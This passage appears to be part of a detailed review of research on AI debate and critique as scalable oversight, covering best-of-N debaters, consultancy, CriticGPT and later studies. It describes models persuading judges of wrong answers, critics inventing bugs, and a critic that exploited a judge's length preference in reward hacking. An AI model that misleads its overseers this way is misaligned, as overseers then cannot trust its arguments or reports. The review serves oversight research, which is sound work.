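Because GPT-4-Turbo was both scorer and judge, Khan and colleagues also gave the finished tournament transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. With each judge, higher-rated debaters still produced more accurate verdicts, although the stronger judges were more accurate overall and separated the debaters more clearly.

The matches in the table also show that much of the gain in persuasiveness carried over to other judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 won 77.4% of its debates against its unsearched version when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 72.8% when Claude 2.1 judged, and 64.3% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. GPT-3.5-Turbo may simply have been a noisier judge, since it also found less difference between the debaters in the last row, which had different underlying models. The decline therefore need not mean that the search exploited quirks of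 the scorer. The rankings changed somewhat, as both new judges placed several of the Claude debaters that used best-of-N lower than GPT-4-Turbo had. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the scorer's preferences and the judges'.

Khan and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and changing the scorer to GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions. Accuracy fell and was less closely related to the debaters' ratings. They conclude that the scorer should match the judge.

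The result could also mean that selection favours speeches that match the judge's preferences, since better evidence should raise a speech's score with any competent scorer. But GPT-4-Base was a poor scorer in other ways. It had a strong bias towards one answer position and gave consistently low probabilities to the debater for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues also reused the Elo ratings from the original tournament, although the new scorer had selected different speeches. The experiment shows that the choice of scorer matters, but it can't separate the effect of mismatched preferences from that of bad scoring. A second instruction-following model of similar ability would have made a better test.

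The researchers also had people judge debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). In 519 verdicts on 32 questions, people were less accurate with both than in any experiment with GPT-4 debaters. This roughly matches the trend among model judges, but the results for the two weak debaters were very similar even though their ratings were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and the best debater. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models differ in what persuades them. Both weak debaters used search, and one used as many samples as the best debater, so this experiment compares underlying models rather than amounts of search.

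### From more persuasive to more truthful

The same problem affects the main result. Khan and colleagues found that the underlying model was the strongest indicator of persuasiveness. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that debates between GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters gave 60% accuracy at every N and debates between GPT-4-Turbo debaters gave 80%. Search would have no effect on accuracy, but accuracy would still rise with Elo because the GPT-4-Turbo debaters have higher ratings. A more capable model may find better evidence in the story, which would make it both more persuasive and more useful to the judge, even if persuasiveness itself did not improve accuracy.

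Khan and colleagues also plotted only the debaters that used best-of-N alone with Claude 2.1 or GPT-4-Turbo, and accuracy still rose with win rate. This plot excludes the weakest models and the debaters that revised their speeches, but still mixes two models. Arnesen and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, call the relationship between skill and accuracy "ambiguous" for the stronger, GPT-4-level debaters. Search added the least persuasiveness for these debaters, so there was little variation and any effect would be hard to detect. The evidence that accuracy rises with debater skill is therefore good across models of different ability, but much weaker across values of N within the best model.

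*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) separates the effect of the objective from that of the model more directly. Its method, DebateQD, mutates a population of debating instructions and tests them in tournaments, running separate searches for persuasion and for truth. Instructions evolved for persuasion carried over better to new questions than those evolved for truth. This supports competition as an objective, but DebateQD evolves general strategies rather than selecting individual speeches, so the result doesn't show what effect best-of-16 had in Khan and colleagues' debates.

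The honest side may also have had an advantage because the models were bad at lying. Companies had trained all of them with human feedback, which encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate may work differently with deceptive models. Early in the project, debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. When the researchers gave the dishonest side tips on deception, accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted it was wrong. A judge can therefore be very accurate in such debates without learning how to handle a determined liar.

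For this reason, Khan and colleagues chose their instructions by Elo rather than accuracy. A debater that concedes whenever it has the wrong answer loses those debates and gets a lower rating, so open concessions would tend to work against the upward trend. Best-of-N should also remove them, because a speech that concedes is unlikely to get the highest score. The sixteen candidates' scores varied more on the wrong side than on the correct side, which suggests that selection had more bad speeches to discard there. If anything, this gave search more room to help the dishonest debater, but it still did not close the gap, which favours their interpretation.

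Subtler effects of honesty training are harder to exclude. A model may avoid conceding but still write a weaker case than it could for an answer it can identify as wrong, and all sixteen samples could share that weakness. Reinforcement learning could make skilful lies more common, so the trend might not continue once the debaters are trained to win.

### Why consultancy got worse

Search had the opposite effect in consultancy. As N rose, consultants convinced the judge more often, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so optimisation mainly improved their arguments for wrong ones, perhaps by letting them explore deceptive approaches.

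Part of the decline follows from arithmetic. Let w꜀ be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes, and wᵢ the share of incorrect ones. Since each answer gets a consultant half the time, judge accuracy is

½ + (w꜀ − wᵢ)/2.

In Fleming's small replication, before any search, the judge believed 39 of 40 correct consultants and 27 of 40 incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 65%. (Fleming reports an average of 57.5%, but the separate figures, 97.5% and 32.5%, average 65%.) The correct consultants had almost no room to improve, so anything that made both kinds more convincing would probably lower accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with their strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At an average agreement of 90%, accuracy can't exceed 60%, which it reaches only if the judge believes every correct consultant and 80% of the incorrect ones.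 A debate judge has to choose one side, so it can't lose accuracy just by becoming more agreeable to everyone.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts to make it less likely to agree with whoever was speaking. With this judge, accuracy rose with the debaters' skill in debate but showed no clear relationship with the consultant's skill in consultancy, where Khan and colleagues had found a decline. The comparison isn't exact, because Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants instead of using best-of-N, but it suggests that much of that decline came from the judge's tendency to agree.

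They also tested stronger versions of the baseline. Averaged over their trained models, accuracy was 68% with ordinary consultancy and 77% with debate. Accuracy with consultancy rose to 72% when the judge assessed a separate consultancy for each answer and the researchers averaged its two verdicts. It reached 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's. Debate's lead therefore fell from nine points to two once the judge could compare cases for both answers. Khan and colleagues compared debate only with ordinary consultancy, so their 22-point gap with model judges probably overstates how much the exchange between the debaters contributed.

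Fabien Roger makes a different objection in his 2024 essay *Open consultancy*. Someone who wanted advice from an untrusted model would have no reason to assign it a random answer, and could instead let it choose one and reward it for convincing the judge. If true answers are easier to defend, the model should learn to choose them. Roger notes that Khan and colleagues' correct consultants were much more convincing than their incorrect ones. The gap narrowed in percentage points as N grew, but Roger expects it to widen in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of convincing the judge divided by the chance of failing. Suppose search raised the correct consultants' chance of convincing the judge from 97.5% to 99% and the incorrect consultants' chance from 67.5% to 80%. The gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 19, and judge accuracy from 65% to 59.5%. But the difference in log odds would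 grow from about 2.9 to 3.2, so a model rewarded on that scale would have more reason to choose the truth. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY if the consultant is trained with reinforcement learning.

One respondent defended random assignment as a way to measure how much information a method of supervision provides. If a model gives correct advice 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always deferring to it, without supervising anything. The comparison would be fairer if debaters could choose their answers too. In a separate reply, Khan disputed the assumption that truth is more convincing in consultancy. Khan could write plausible arguments that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept either. In a debate, the judge would have to compare them. On the QuALITY questions,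 judges believed correct consultants far more often than incorrect ones, which supports Roger's assumption. Khan's objection matters more when the judge lacks the skill to assess an argument, which is a different problem from lacking the text.

### The dispute over the title

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* does not mention stories or hidden text in its title. When the authors announced the paper on an online forum, one reader complained that the abstract overstated the results and should name the dataset and say that the debaters knew more than judges of otherwise similar ability. The reader argued that hiding a story is a narrow test because the supervisor is equally intelligent and only lacks information, whereas future supervisors may also reason less well than the systems they supervise. The reader also argued that the paper had found a case in which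 debate worked, rather than choosing an interesting task and then finding that debate worked on it.

Khan and colleagues largely agreed. They replied that they had wanted to keep the abstract short and would add qualifications. They also said that they had tested the relationship between Elo and accuracy only on QuALITY, that their earlier attempts without hidden text had failed, and that they had made little progress with judges weaker than GPT-4. The abstract in their revised version, from July 2024, says that the result is for the QuALITY comprehension task, but the abstract in the published conference record lacks this phrase.

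A second reader argued that people working on AI governance might read only the title and conclude that more persuasive AI is generally more truthful. This reader suggested changing "Leads" to "Led" or adding "In our experiments". The authors kept the title. The reader who had criticised the abstract had thought it was acceptable, because titles have little room for caveats and most papers leave them out.

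In another exchange, about the word "persuasive", a commenter had expected the debaters to have trained against the judge and thought the result generalised much less without such training. One author replied that best-of-N against the judge reasonably approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but that real training could apply far more optimisation pressure and produce a wider range of Elo ratings.

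## Improving a speech through criticism and revision

In the lighthouse debate, Best-of-N can't select a speech that mentions the four cans of oil if none of the debater's drafts does. In critique-and-refine, a model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it in response, so the final speech can include evidence that no draft contained.

This helps only if the critic finds things the debater usually misses. Suppose the debater mentions the cans in 2% of its speeches, as before, and a critic told to look for better evidence mentions them in 10% of its critiques. The chance that at least one of eight critiques mentions them is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, compared with about 28% for sixteen speeches written without a critic. But a scorer still has to choose which critique the debater will follow. If it picks a critique about the cans only half the time when there is one, the chance that the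 debater hears about them also falls to about 28%. In this invented example, the scorer's mistakes cancel the benefit of a critic that mentions the evidence five times as often as the debater.

### Origins of the method

The idea of choosing among several critiques before rewriting comes from Saunders, Yeh and colleagues' *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a passage, criticise the summary and rewrite it. In one example, the summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, and the rewrite placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

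Saunders and colleagues compared these rewrites with ones the model produced without a critique. For large models, a critique seemed to help only when they sampled several and kept the one the model rated most helpful. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of rewriting. The computation required was already a concern in 2022. With roughly equal computation, picking the best of eight new summaries worked about as well as rewriting from a selected critique, and picking the best of eight rewrites made without a critique may have worked better.

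The critiques identified real defects. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their human author had added deliberately. People who saw eight model-written critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people who saw none. The author accepted a similar share of both groups' objections as valid, 71% with the critiques and 73% without.

*Self-Refine* (2023) uses no additional training. A single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, with a different prompt for each step. It repeats the feedback and rewriting until it meets a stopping condition.

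### The procedure in debates

Khan and colleagues used critique-and-refine in the same hidden-text debates as best-of-N. A full turn has five steps:

1. The debater writes several drafts, and a scorer keeps the most persuasive.
2. A critic that can read the story writes several critiques of that draft.
3. A second scorer answers yes or no to whether each critique is helpful, and the critique with the highest probability of "yes" goes to the debater.
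4. The debater writes as many rewrites as there were drafts.
5. The first scorer keeps the most persuasive rewrite.

A debater labelled Bo4 c8 writes four drafts, gets eight critiques and writes four rewrites. A debater labelled c16 writes one draft, gets sixteen critiques and writes one rewrite, so no scorer selects its speech for persuasiveness.

According to its instructions, the critic's most important job is to point out better quotations from the story. In the second round, it also suggests stronger attacks on the opponent's case, which could help the debater refute it. But the critic helps the debater defend whichever answer it has been given. If the story doesn't support that answer, the instructions tell the critic to help the debater argue without quotations.

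The second scorer, like the first, can't read the story, so it can't tell whether a suggested quotation comes from the right scene or even appears in the story. Khan and colleagues list misquotation by the critic as a problem still to fix.

Revision also caused problems. Debaters conceded more often after criticism, because the critic could ask those defending a wrong answer for evidence that the story did not contain. The researchers therefore told debaters not to concede and let them ignore advice that would weaken their case. They limited critiques to two points, because debaters who received five tried to use them all and broke the word limit. They also rejected rewrites that mentioned the critique, which were more common from debaters defending the wrong answer.

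In the published algorithm, a rewrite replaces the draft even if the scorer would have rated the draft higher. The draft went into the debate only when Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds to revise it. Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, normally had their model compare the rewrite with the original, so it could keep a good first attempt.

### Revision and selection at equal cost

A turn with N drafts, N rewrites and C critiques takes 2N + C calls to the models that write speeches and critiques. Bo4 c8 therefore takes 2 × 4 + 8 = 16 calls, the same as Bo16, and the scorers rate sixteen texts in each case. With spare speeches included, however, Bo16 took 48 samples per turn, while Bo4 c8 took 32, assuming the researchers drew no spare critiques.

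Khan and colleagues found that revision made debaters more persuasive than the plain model, but less persuasive than best-of-N. Combining the two methods was competitive with best-of-N alone, but worse for the same number of calls. Bo4 c8 never played Bo16 directly, so this conclusion is based on the fitted ratings and on matches like those below. The table gives the percentage of debates won by the first debater named.

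| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1: c2 against Bo1 | 54.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: c16 against Bo1 | 50.4 | 50.6 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: Bo4 against c16 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: Bo8 against Bo4 c8 | 57.3 | 53.6 | 50.2 |
| Claude 2.1: Bo4 against c16 | 57.0 | 54.7 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2.1: Bo8 against Bo4 c8 | 50.9 | 47.0 | 44.0 |

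When GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, revising a speech using sixteen critiques gave almost no advantage over a single unrevised speech. Best-of-8 sampling (Bo8) also beat best-of-4 sampling with eight critiques (Bo4 c8), while using half as many calls.

The tournament had nine matches between a best-of-N debater and a revising debater built on the same model. In all nine, the best-of-N debater won most often when GPT-4-Turbo judged and least often when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. GPT-4-Turbo had also scored the speeches, so part of best-of-N's lead probably came from fitting speeches to that judge's preferences. Bo4 c8 used the same scorer but chose its final speech from only four. A noisier judge would pull win rates towards 50%, which could explain the fall from 57.3% to 50.2% but not Claude 2.1's 44.0% with best-of-8. Each figure comes from 582 debates, so chance would typically move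 it by about two percentage points.

Khan and colleagues suggest that writing useful critiques is harder than recognising good arguments. This fits the earlier finding that critiques helped with summaries only after selection. But the design of the comparison also favoured best-of-N, which selects speeches by nearly the same criterion the judge uses, while the critique method selects critiques for helpfulness. A better test would have used the best-of-N scorer to select from a single pool of drafts and rewrites. If it mostly selected rewrites, the critiques would be improving the speeches, and the remaining weakness would be that the method produces so few candidates.

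### Longer speeches

In early trials, revised speeches won more often than unrevised ones, but they were also much longer. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge just preferred longer speeches, so they ran a small tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo had target speech lengths of 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, ratings rose clearly with length. They therefore kept speeches in the main experiments between 70 and 150 words.

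Revised speeches still tended to be longer within that range, so length could explain some of revision's small gains over the plain model. It can't explain why best-of-N beat revision when GPT-4-Turbo judged, since a preference for longer speeches would have helped revision. It might explain why revision did better when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, but the researchers reported the length test for only one judge.

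Debaters that used either revision or best-of-N included more verified quotations, on average, than debaters that used neither, so the extra words were not all padding. Some of these quotations could still have been genuine lines from the wrong scene.

People also judged debates with revised speeches, in a trial of 336 verdicts on 16 questions. They were about as accurate as judges in the other human trials with GPT-4 debaters. The trial included no unrevised debates on the same questions, so it can't show whether revision helped.

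Length bias was still a problem in 2026. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic with no limits on its speech soon dominated the game by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length.

### Searching over the critiques

In debate, a critique is usually a private note to the debater. It can also go straight to the person evaluating an answer, and a search can then look for a better critique. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them and rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used it both to train CriticGPT and to guide the search.

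CriticGPT's critiques consist of comments attached to quoted pieces of code. The search forces it to start a quotation and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to start another quotation, and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds it has produced 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 critiques. It then returns the one with the highest value of

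reward score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ sets how much extra comments are worth. For example, if a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with four comments scores 0.7, the search picks the longer critique when λ is above 0.15.

Longer critiques find more real bugs but also invent more. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of naming a particular bug and a 10% chance of inventing one. A critique with two comments names the bug 36% of the time and includes an invented one 19% of the time. With five comments, these rise to 67% and 41%. McAleese and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied λ on code with bugs that people had already caught. Without the search, their trained critic invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but could also miss more serious ones. The search made its critiques more thorough. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be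 best for training, and they still considered the rate of invented bugs quite high.

In one example, CriticGPT reviews a program that should open files only in a folder called /safedir. The program checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objects that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name, such as /safedir2. A programmer can verify this objection in seconds. In a second example, about an encryption program, at least one of the critic's comments describes a bug that does not exist. A debate judge who could not check the code might find the false objection as convincing as the correct one.

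On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone but invented fewer problems. Written critiques also caught errors that a simpler classifier missed. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong about whether someone had tampered with the code, critics found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A yes-or-no scorer may therefore rate a flawed answer highly even when a similar model could explain the flaw.

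McAleese and colleagues found that critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help people judge solutions to harder programming problems. They sampled many solutions to find pairs, one correct and one incorrect, that people struggled to tell apart. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The researchers suspected an imbalance in computation, because they had searched extensively for the solutions but sampled only one critique of each. They did not test whether searching over critiques would have fixed this.

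### Critics since 2024

This work was an early stage in automated code review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that by late 2025 a reviewing model checked every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Trębacz, who had devised the search for CriticGPT, reported that giving the reviewer the whole codebase worked much better than showing it only the changed lines. However, the positive reactions don't show how many of the reported bugs were real.

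A system can also combine many critiques instead of choosing one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment by Zeng and colleagues on 1,000 code changes, in which combining several reviews raised F1, a measure that balances missed bugs against false alarms, by up to 43.67%. The paper pools the findings of repeated independent readings and reports the false-alarm rate alongside the share of errors found, since pooling can increase both.

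Other researchers have trained critics to find errors they would otherwise miss. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model trained only on examples accepted 98.8% of correct answers to maths problems but caught only 11.4% of wrong ones. Sampling more critiques from such a model would mostly produce more approvals. With an added reward for accurate critiques, the model caught 57.3% of wrong reasoning steps, up from 31.6%. *Critique-RL* (2025) gives examples in which a critic trained with reinforcement learning found errors that its predecessor had missed, and the revised answer was then correct.

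The choice of reward matters for debate because a critic can be persuasive without being right. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic for judging solutions correctly and for how much its advice improves the rewrite. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to find faults in mathematical proofs and adds a second layer of checking, which substantially reduced the number of invented faults. In a debate, an opponent who exposes false objections could provide that second check.

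*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that a draft followed by three rounds of criticism and rewriting takes seven model calls, so it should be compared with seven independent attempts. In that paper, repeated sampling beat Self-Refine on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters when both used the same amount of computation. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) found that 35% of initial solutions had stopped changing after one revision. Its method saves computation by starting a new solution at that point, and it matched majority voting on three of five maths benchmarks.

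Training can reverse the result. *PAG* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to check and correct its own maths. After this training, eight solutions with one correction each beat 64 independent solutions, using a quarter of the samples. These comparisons used majority voting over final answers, which has no direct equivalent for debate speeches, so they don't show whether a trained critic would beat best-of-16 in a debate.

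A critic can also make a search worse. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied critics that advise an automated search for machine-learning models. Because the search keeps its best result so far, it can tolerate random bad advice, but advice that is consistently wrong in one direction can do lasting harm. The paper recommends testing any critic by comparing the search with and without it on the same budget.

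On code and logic problems, a judge may get most of the benefit of a full debate from a critique alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, and that one independent critique recovered most of debate's advantage with less compute. The critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

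## Selection when the judge sees the whole problem

When the judge has the whole problem, such as a maths question or a computer program, a debater can help only by doing reasoning that the judge would not have done alone. In debates about a story the judge can't read, the judge learns something from almost any genuine quotation.

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. It starts with a running best of 0 and updates it whenever it finds a larger number. A critic objects that the program returns 0 for the list −3, −1. A programmer can check this refutation in seconds. But it helps only judges who can follow the program and wouldn't have tried negative numbers themselves. Other judges either don't need the objection or can't tell it from a false one.

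A judge who can see the problem also has more to lose. Let a be the judge's accuracy alone, r the share of its errors that a debate corrects, and s the share of its correct verdicts that a debate overturns. Accuracy after the debate is

a + (1 − a)r − as.

A debate that corrects 30% of errors and overturns 10% of correct verdicts raises a judge who starts at 50% accuracy, roughly where GPT-4-Turbo started without the stories, to 60%, but lowers a judge who starts at 80% to 78%. To leave the second judge's accuracy unchanged, a debate must correct errors at four times the rate at which it overturns correct verdicts.

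### Early tests without hidden text

Before they settled on stories, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 argued for two possible answers to each question and also judged the debate. They used ten datasets, including MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects. Debate was less accurate than a single model on all of them except TruthfulQA, whose questions can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The comparison was demanding because the single model's score was its best across four prompting methods.

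GPT-4 alone already scored above 70% on these datasets, so Khan and colleagues tested whether debate would do better on questions the judge found hard. They used GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, but the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to build a persuasive case. The researchers also had GPT-4 debate before a weaker judge, Claude 2, and again found no improvement over the judge answering alone. They suspected Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments.

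Debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded, or admitted to errors they had introduced to reach it. Concessions should have made the judge's task easier, so they can't explain why debate failed. But they meant the judge rarely saw a debater determined to defend a wrong answer.

Molloy, who worked on these tests, later wrote in an online discussion that they were not very strong evidence. The team had spent only a few weeks on them, and Molloy thought that better prompts or best-of-N might still make debate work. Molloy suggested a fairer test with GPT-5 debaters and a GPT-4 judge, on tasks where GPT-5 alone does much better than GPT-4. If debate didn't help there, Molloy would lose some confidence in it.

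### Four speeches on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine datasets and about five million calls to language models. For three of the datasets, they hid an article from the judge, as Khan and colleagues had hidden the stories. For the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these were text-only and covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, graduate science, school maths and formal logic, and the sixth also included images.

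In the logic dataset, PrOntoQA, the judge sees a list of facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and must decide whether a conclusion about Fae follows. Kenton and colleagues made each wrong answer by taking the correct chain of reasoning and negating statements in it. To refute a wrong answer, a debater only has to point to a statement in it that contradicts the listed facts.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, argued both sides over three rounds. For each speech, it wrote four candidates and then picked the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues had instead used the judge's model to score each candidate separately against a dummy line. Kenton and colleagues had no access to the probabilities that method needs. They also thought it more principled to compare the candidates with each other, and they expected the debaters' model to be the best judge of them.

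On the five text-only datasets with nothing hidden from the judge, the benefit of debate depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate than alone (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. This roughly fits the idea that only judges of middling ability can benefit.

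Kenton and colleagues then repeated the debates with one speech sampled per turn instead of the best of four, and judge accuracy did not fall substantially. In a separate tournament, best-of-4 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's Elo rating but did not significantly raise accuracy. Researchers use best-of-N as a stand-in for training, so Kenton and colleagues called the result a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. They said the same of their finding that three rounds were no better than one, though they noted that trained debaters might learn to use the extra rounds to answer their opponents.

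### Why accuracy did not follow persuasiveness

The rise in Elo is weak evidence that the speeches improved in substance. Gemini 1.5 Pro both picked the speeches and judged the tournament, so a higher win rate was close to guaranteed. The tournament also used only opening speeches, which the debaters wrote at the same time, so selection could not have favoured replies to an opponent's arguments.

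In the debates that measured accuracy, both sides used search. If best-of-4 adds 50 points to a debater's ratings for both correct and incorrect answers, its speeches become more persuasive, but the gap between the two ratings does not change, and neither does the predicted accuracy. On the text-only datasets where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found no clear tendency for this gap to widen as debaters grew stronger.

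Four candidates may also be too few. A refutation that appears in 2% of speeches would appear in at most 8% of those that best-of-4 selects. Arcadia Alignment later reported accuracy gains of 20–40% with best-of-10 on problems the judge could see, although their search covered solutions as well as speeches. Still, four candidates were enough to change who won in Khan and colleagues' tournament, where Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 beat the same model without search in about 60% of debates. A small N could therefore explain why rare refutations stayed rare, but it could not explain why persuasiveness rose while accuracy did not.

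The study could also have missed a small gain. The five text-only datasets with nothing hidden from the judge have 640 questions in total. If accuracy is about 75%, chance could produce a difference of nearly five points between two independent sets of 640 verdicts. Using the same questions in both conditions should narrow that margin, but an improvement of two or three points might still go undetected.

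Best-of-4 brought no significant gain even when Gemini 1.5 Pro was both scorer and judge, so the choice of scorer matters less than one might expect. A mismatch between scorer and judge could have explained the lack of gain, since a speech that Gemini 1.5 Pro rates as persuasive may not persuade GPT-3.5, and Khan and colleagues had found that a mismatched scorer weakened the link between Elo and accuracy.

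Some questions, such as the school maths problems, were probably too easy for debate to matter, and others, such as the graduate science questions, may have been too hard for the debaters. But the result also covers the three datasets with a hidden article, where judges plainly needed the debaters, so the visibility of the problem can't be the whole explanation. The result also conflicts somewhat with that of Khan and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues note that the earlier paper did not directly report how N affected judge accuracy, but that its results suggest a larger N raised Elo and accuracy rose with Elo, though perhaps less for the stronger debaters.

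The most informative evidence comes from 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly, half from PrOntoQA and half from TruthfulQA. Kenton and colleagues read the transcripts and classified the causes of the errors.

| Main cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's logical error | 11 | 1 |
| Poor debating by the honest side | 1 | 2 |
| Ambiguous question, read to suit the wrong answer | 0 | 6 |
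| Judge inattentive | 0 | 2 |
| Judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

Better speeches from the honest side would directly address only three of the 24 errors. In the PrOntoQA debates, the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw, but the judge failed to use it. Where a refutation is already in the transcript, finding another does little good. An inattentive judge might have noticed a clearer refutation, but search could equally have helped the dishonest side exploit the ambiguous questions. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often search prevented an error.

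Making the judge reason step by step before its verdict tended to lower accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than to judge debates, and propose training judges for the task.

### Debaters who choose their own answers

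In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, which came close to the test Molloy had suggested. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, debated with the even smaller Qwen3-4B as judge. The problems came from BigCodeBench+, a set of Python tasks with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

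Nobody assigned the debaters an answer. In the single-proposer format, one model wrote a solution and a critic debated it. In the dual-proposer format, two models each wrote a solution and then debated. After the solutions came two rounds of speeches, with both sides speaking at once. The judge ruled on each solution separately, so it could approve both or reject both.

In best-of-4, a debater wrote four candidate speeches and used the one with the highest score. The solutions stayed fixed, so search could change how well a debater argued for its solution but could not replace a wrong solution with a right one.

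The study had 16 conditions, combining two datasets, two pairs of models, one or two proposers, and one or four candidate speeches. The judge's verdicts were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 conditions, about the same in four, and more accurate in one. Kenton and colleagues had found that debate outperformed consultancy on all their tasks, but their consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and Nakasako's consultants defended solutions they had written themselves, which makes consultancy a stronger baseline.

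When the judge saw the solutions without any speeches, it was about as accurate as with either format, or more accurate, in nearly every condition. Elasky and Nakasako conclude that any advantage over a judge working alone came from seeing a stronger model's solution, and that the arguments added nothing measurable.

They do report one advantage on the hardest questions, where answer accuracy was 18.4 points higher with single-proposer debate than with consultancy. They attribute this to the critic making the proposer address possible flaws. But if the solution is written before the speeches, it is hard to see how the speeches could improve it. The judge's verdicts on those questions were still more accurate after consultancy.

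### When both solutions are wrong

Debate lowered the judge's accuracy mainly by making it approve wrong solutions. On the coding tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge approved 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. In rounds where both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate.

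Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. That inference is sound when the debaters are assigned two answers, one of which is correct. It also holds in an open format that Kenton and colleagues tested, in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to defend the alternative. When the first debater chose wrongly, the second was right, and the judge caught the error much more often than in consultancy where the consultant chose its answer. The inference is unsound when both debaters write their own programs, because both programs can be wrong.

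But that inference would lead the judge to approve only one of two wrong solutions, and a rate of 90% almost certainly means it usually approved both. Preliminary data from the study also suggest judges were biased towards calling both solutions correct.

The rules gave debaters little reason to prevent this. In the 2018 debate game, one side's loss is the other's gain. Here the judge can approve both programs, so a debater doesn't gain by exposing a bug in the other program, and it loses if its own program has the same bug. Shared bugs may have been common. GPT-5-mini solved about 84% of the coding tasks, so two independent attempts would both succeed about 71% of the time. But both succeeded in 82% of rounds, so the two debaters mostly failed on the same tasks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that researchers abandoned the dual-proposer format early on because they realised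 debaters had no incentive to engage with each other.

Some of the solutions that counted as wrong may also have been right. In an appendix, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026, joint first authors Elasky and Nakasako) attributes the 90% figure to faulty task descriptions and tests rather than to debate itself. In one task, a program must list the days in a range, including both endpoints. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, but both failed the test. A review of all 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench flagged problems in 646.

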